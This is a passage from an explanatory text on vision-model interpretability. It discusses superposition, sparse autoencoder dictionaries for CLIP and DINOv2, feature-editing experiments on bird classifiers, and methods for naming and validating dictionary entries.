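Most explanations so far cover one or a few features at a time. Researchers have also tried to list every feature an image model represents. If the complete list were short, people could learn it and follow every decision the model makes. Attempts from 2025 and 2026 produced lists of thousands of features, although only a few are active in any one patch of an image.

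### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Many units in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, much as the red-eye feature of the cowbird classifier also responded to other things in other birds. We therefore can't list the network's features simply by writing down what activates each unit.

A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022). Each feature is a direction in the activations and involves many units. A space of 768 dimensions, a common size for image models, can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a network of this size represented 32,000 features, each unit would be involved in about 42 of them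 on average, even if every feature used only one unit.

Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768, or 0.036. Suppose eight features are active, each with a strength of 1, and the network reads one of them by measuring the activations along its direction. The other seven add noise of about √7 × 0.036, or 0.10, which is easy to tolerate. If all 32,000 were active, the noise would be more than six times as strong as the feature.

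### Rewriting activations with a large dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that someone trains on the activations of a larger one, which stays fixed. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the form

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{dec})+b_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}$$

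where *x* is a list of activations. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. The numbers in *f*(*x*) give the strength of each dictionary entry, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, a weighted sum of the active entries plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. If an entry is at right angles to the others and the activations have a strength of *c* along its direction, the sum of the two terms is smallest when the entry's value is *c* − $\lambda$/2, or 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and a strength of 0.08 becomes 0.

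The penalty therefore weakens even the entries it keeps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes designs meant to avoid this problem. One, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries. Another, BatchTopK, applies the limit across many examples together, so complicated ones can use more entries.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training. As the same review points out, this size is different from the unknown number of features in the network, so a dictionary with 32,000 entries doesn't show that the network has 32,000 features. And if two features always occur together, good reconstruction alone gives no reliable way to tell them apart, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

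### Removing blue feathers from a blue jay

Stevens and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 entries for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, and for DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels or captions. Both models cut a picture into square patches and keep a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. The researchers turned CLIP into a bird classifier by training a linear layer on its output, and this classifier got 79.9% of the CUB-2011 birds right.

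In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found an entry that responds to blue feathers. When they reduced its strength, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing an entry for yellow feathers changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing one for a black necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler. In a similar test on DINOv2, where a linear layer labeled each patch of a scene, suppressing a car entry removed the cars, and also a van, from the labels.

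These edits change activations directly, so no image generator can slip in other changes. They also leave alone whatever the dictionary failed to capture. The researchers first record the reconstruction error, $e=x-\hat x$, then change one entry and add the error back:

$$x'=e+\hat x'$$

This isolates the effect of the chosen entry, but it also means the test would work with a very incomplete dictionary. Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by hand and don't report how many entries are typically active, how large the reconstruction error is or what share of the entries people can name. The edits are good evidence that the classifier uses some nameable features, but weak evidence of how many there are.

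### Eight entries at a time out of 32,000

Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 entries, with an average of eight active per token. The reconstruction explains over 88% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, less than 12%, could still matter to a classifier, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with a small network.

"Few features" can mean that few are active in one picture, or that few are enough to describe the classifier on all pictures. DINOv2 clearly meets the first description for a single patch, since eight entries are only 0.025% of the dictionary. A whole picture has 261 tokens, including five that hold information about the picture as a whole. If no entry repeated, an average picture would use 2,088 entries (8 × 261), or about 6.5% of the dictionary. The real number is smaller because neighbouring patches often show the same thing, but it could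 still be far more than a person would want to read.

The second description fits much less well. If all entries were active equally often, someone who learned the names of 1,000 entries would recognise 3% of the active ones, or about one entry for every four patches. Some entries are more common than others, so a well-chosen thousand would do better. But Fel and colleagues found that a linear classifier for the ImageNet classes uses a broad and scattered part of the dictionary, broader than the parts used for outlining objects or estimating depth.

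They suggest this is because classification has so many outputs. The result may therefore not hold for a network that gives a face a single score. The bird classifiers built with 50 features in total fit both descriptions, but only because their designers imposed those limits.

Learning the entries' names would not always be enough, either. For several animals, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries was active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They disappear when someone masks the animal, so they depend on an animal elsewhere in the picture and aren't simply detectors of grass or sky. A heat map of such an entry would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

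### Describing CLIP's parts in words

Another way to get a complete list is to describe the network's existing parts. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) does this for CLIP's attention heads, which collect information from different patches. CLIP represents a picture as a sum of contributions from its layers, and each attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads. Because CLIP places pictures and sentences in the same space, a researcher can compare a head's contribution with a sentence.

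In one version of CLIP, most of the direct effect on the output came from 64 heads in the last four attention layers. For each head, a program picked sentences from a pool of 3,498, most of them written by ChatGPT. It first chose the sentence whose direction explained the most variation in the head's output, then removed that direction and repeated the search on what was left. One head's sentences were about shapes, such as "A semicircular arch", and other heads' sentences were about colours, textures, places or the number of objects.

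The researchers then kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 chosen directions, and replaced the rest of the network's direct contributions with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25% to 72.77%. This small drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the names describe the heads almost completely. Each head in this version of CLIP passes on only 64 numbers, so its contributions span at most 64 dimensions, and any 60 independent directions among them would cover almost all of those contributions, whatever the directions were called. Better evidence for the names is that the written descriptions kept more accuracy than common words or random directions did, at every list length from 10 to 60.

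An intervention also supports some of the names. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of water birds and land birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds, and CLIP often relies on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head whose sentences concerned places with its average. Accuracy on the group of pictures where CLIP did worst rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In a larger version of CLIP, removing the place heads raised it only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

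The list is long for the classifier as a whole, since 64 heads with 60 directions each make 3,840 directions. It is also long for a single picture, because every head contributes to every picture. Gandelsman and colleagues found some heads without a clear role. They suggest that some of these may have no single meaning, that the pool of candidate sentences may lack the right one, or that some heads may make sense only in combination.

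### How well the names fit

People usually name a dictionary entry by looking at the pictures that activate it most. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that these pictures can look consistent even if the entry doesn't affect the output. The name can also be wrong. Stevens and colleagues found an entry in CLIP that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The most similar entry in DINOv2 also responded to Brazilian pictures, but "Brazil" would have been the wrong name for it, because the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.

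Checking thousands of entries this way takes too long. For language models, a second language model can suggest names, but *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) noted that vision had no equivalent. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted the procedure to pictures in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They cut each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model write a caption for every square. A language model read the captions from five pictures that strongly activated an entry, along with the entry's strength in each square, and proposed a name. It then used the name to predict the entry's strength in ten other pictures, five of them random. They scored the name by the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

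The researchers scored 200 entries for each combination of autoencoder, image model and photo collection. The table gives their results for DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes. The matching-pursuit design picks entries one at a time, choosing each to account for what the earlier ones did not.

| Autoencoder | Entries active | Variance reconstructed | Average name score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 50% | 93% | 0.28 |
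| TopK | 20% | 92% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 98% | 0.43 |

Across all 27 combinations, the reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance, while the average name scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A name with the best average score would account for about a fifth of the variation in its entry's strength (0.43² ≈ 0.19). A dictionary can therefore reproduce the activations almost perfectly even when its names leave most of that variation unexplained.

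The test itself may explain some of the shortfall, because captions leave out visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean an entry is hard to understand. They also asked 16 people to name two entries from the pictures themselves and predict their strengths. The participants averaged 0.51 on an entry about branches, where the language model scored 0.66, and 0.63 on one about water, where it scored 0.88. Relying on captions evidently didn't hurt the model much on these two entries, but two are too few to draw conclusions about the rest of the dictionary.

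Chiaburu and colleagues compared the name score with several existing measures of dictionary quality, including one that measures whether an entry responds to similar pictures. The name score did not correlate strongly with any of them.

### Entries that split or change between runs

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce dictionaries with different entries. Fel and colleagues regard this as a serious problem, because an explanation shouldn't depend on the random numbers at the start of training. To fix it, they require every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which they report makes the dictionaries reproducible. However, a reproducible dictionary could still be misleading.

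A larger dictionary may also divide one feature among several entries. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the example of "striped belly", which might become one entry for stripes and another for bellies. A related problem is absorption, in which a general entry stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. For example, an entry for red feathers might not respond to cardinals because the dictionary has a cardinal entry. Suppressing "red feathers" would then not affect how the classifier labels a cardinal, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the bird's colour.

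To allow for splitting, Klotz and colleagues matched each annotated bird attribute to a group of up to three dictionary entries. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries on CLIP's representations of birds, usually with 32 entries active per picture. Groups matched the annotations better than single entries did, which supports the idea that attributes are often split. But every dictionary did much worse than linear probes trained on the same representations. Groups of up to three entries therefore missed much of the information about the attributes in CLIP's representations.

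They also tested whether the matched entries respond to the attribute itself. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for instance from a plain to a spotted breast, and the researchers checked the edits and removed failures by hand. The score is

$$\Delta_{add}-\Delta_{rem}$$

where $\Delta_{add}$ is the average change in whether any entry matched to the new attribute is active, and $\Delta_{rem}$ is the same for the old attribute. If the right entries switched on and off in every pair, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2.

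Larger dictionaries were not reliably better. With TopK, the match to the annotations improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply. With BatchTopK, both measures peaked at moderate sizes, with the best match at 512 entries. Shorter lists may therefore work in a narrow field such as birds. But the test covers only attributes that annotators had already named, so it can't show that 512 entries would describe everything a bird classifier uses.

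### Would a random dictionary do as well?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the directions of the entries or their patterns of activity at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behavior. High scores on such tests therefore can't show that training found the network's own features. Tests with random weights revealed the same weakness in some heat maps.

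*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results, finding valid and interpretable features in several kinds of image model. The edit test of Klotz and colleagues is a more direct reply, because its score fell almost to zero with an untrained autoencoder or random activations. Trained dictionaries therefore seem to contain real information about the attributes, even if common measures fail to distinguish them from these controls.

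The list could also have the wrong form. Fel and colleagues found that three entries were active in practically every picture and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Other entries came in opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts. The researchers hypothesise that a token may be better described by its closeness to several typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Some signs in the data support this. If it is correct, splitting the activations into separate directions would make the list longer than necessary.

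### A face classifier written as a sum of entries

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) applies a dictionary to a linear classifier of facial attributes, trained on CLIP's representations of the CelebA portraits. If $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights and the representation *x* is approximately a sum of entries $w_i$ with strengths $z_i$, the score is approximately

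$$\theta^{\top}x\approx\sum_i z_i\,(w_i^{\top}\theta)$$

The number in brackets is the weight of entry *i* in the decision. The method names each entry after the closest match among 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. This always produces a name, even when none of the 15,000 fits, so a list of heavily weighted words can look more meaningful than it is.

An entry with a large weight can also have low coverage. For example, an entry for eyepatches could explain very little of the variation in scores because so few portraits include an eyepatch.

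The same sum would also let a researcher measure how many entries are needed to explain a face classifier's score. The researcher could add entries one at a time, starting with those that explain the most variance in the score, and count how many it takes to reach 50% or 90% coverage on new portraits. They could then replace each entry's strength with a prediction based only on its name and measure how much of that coverage remains.
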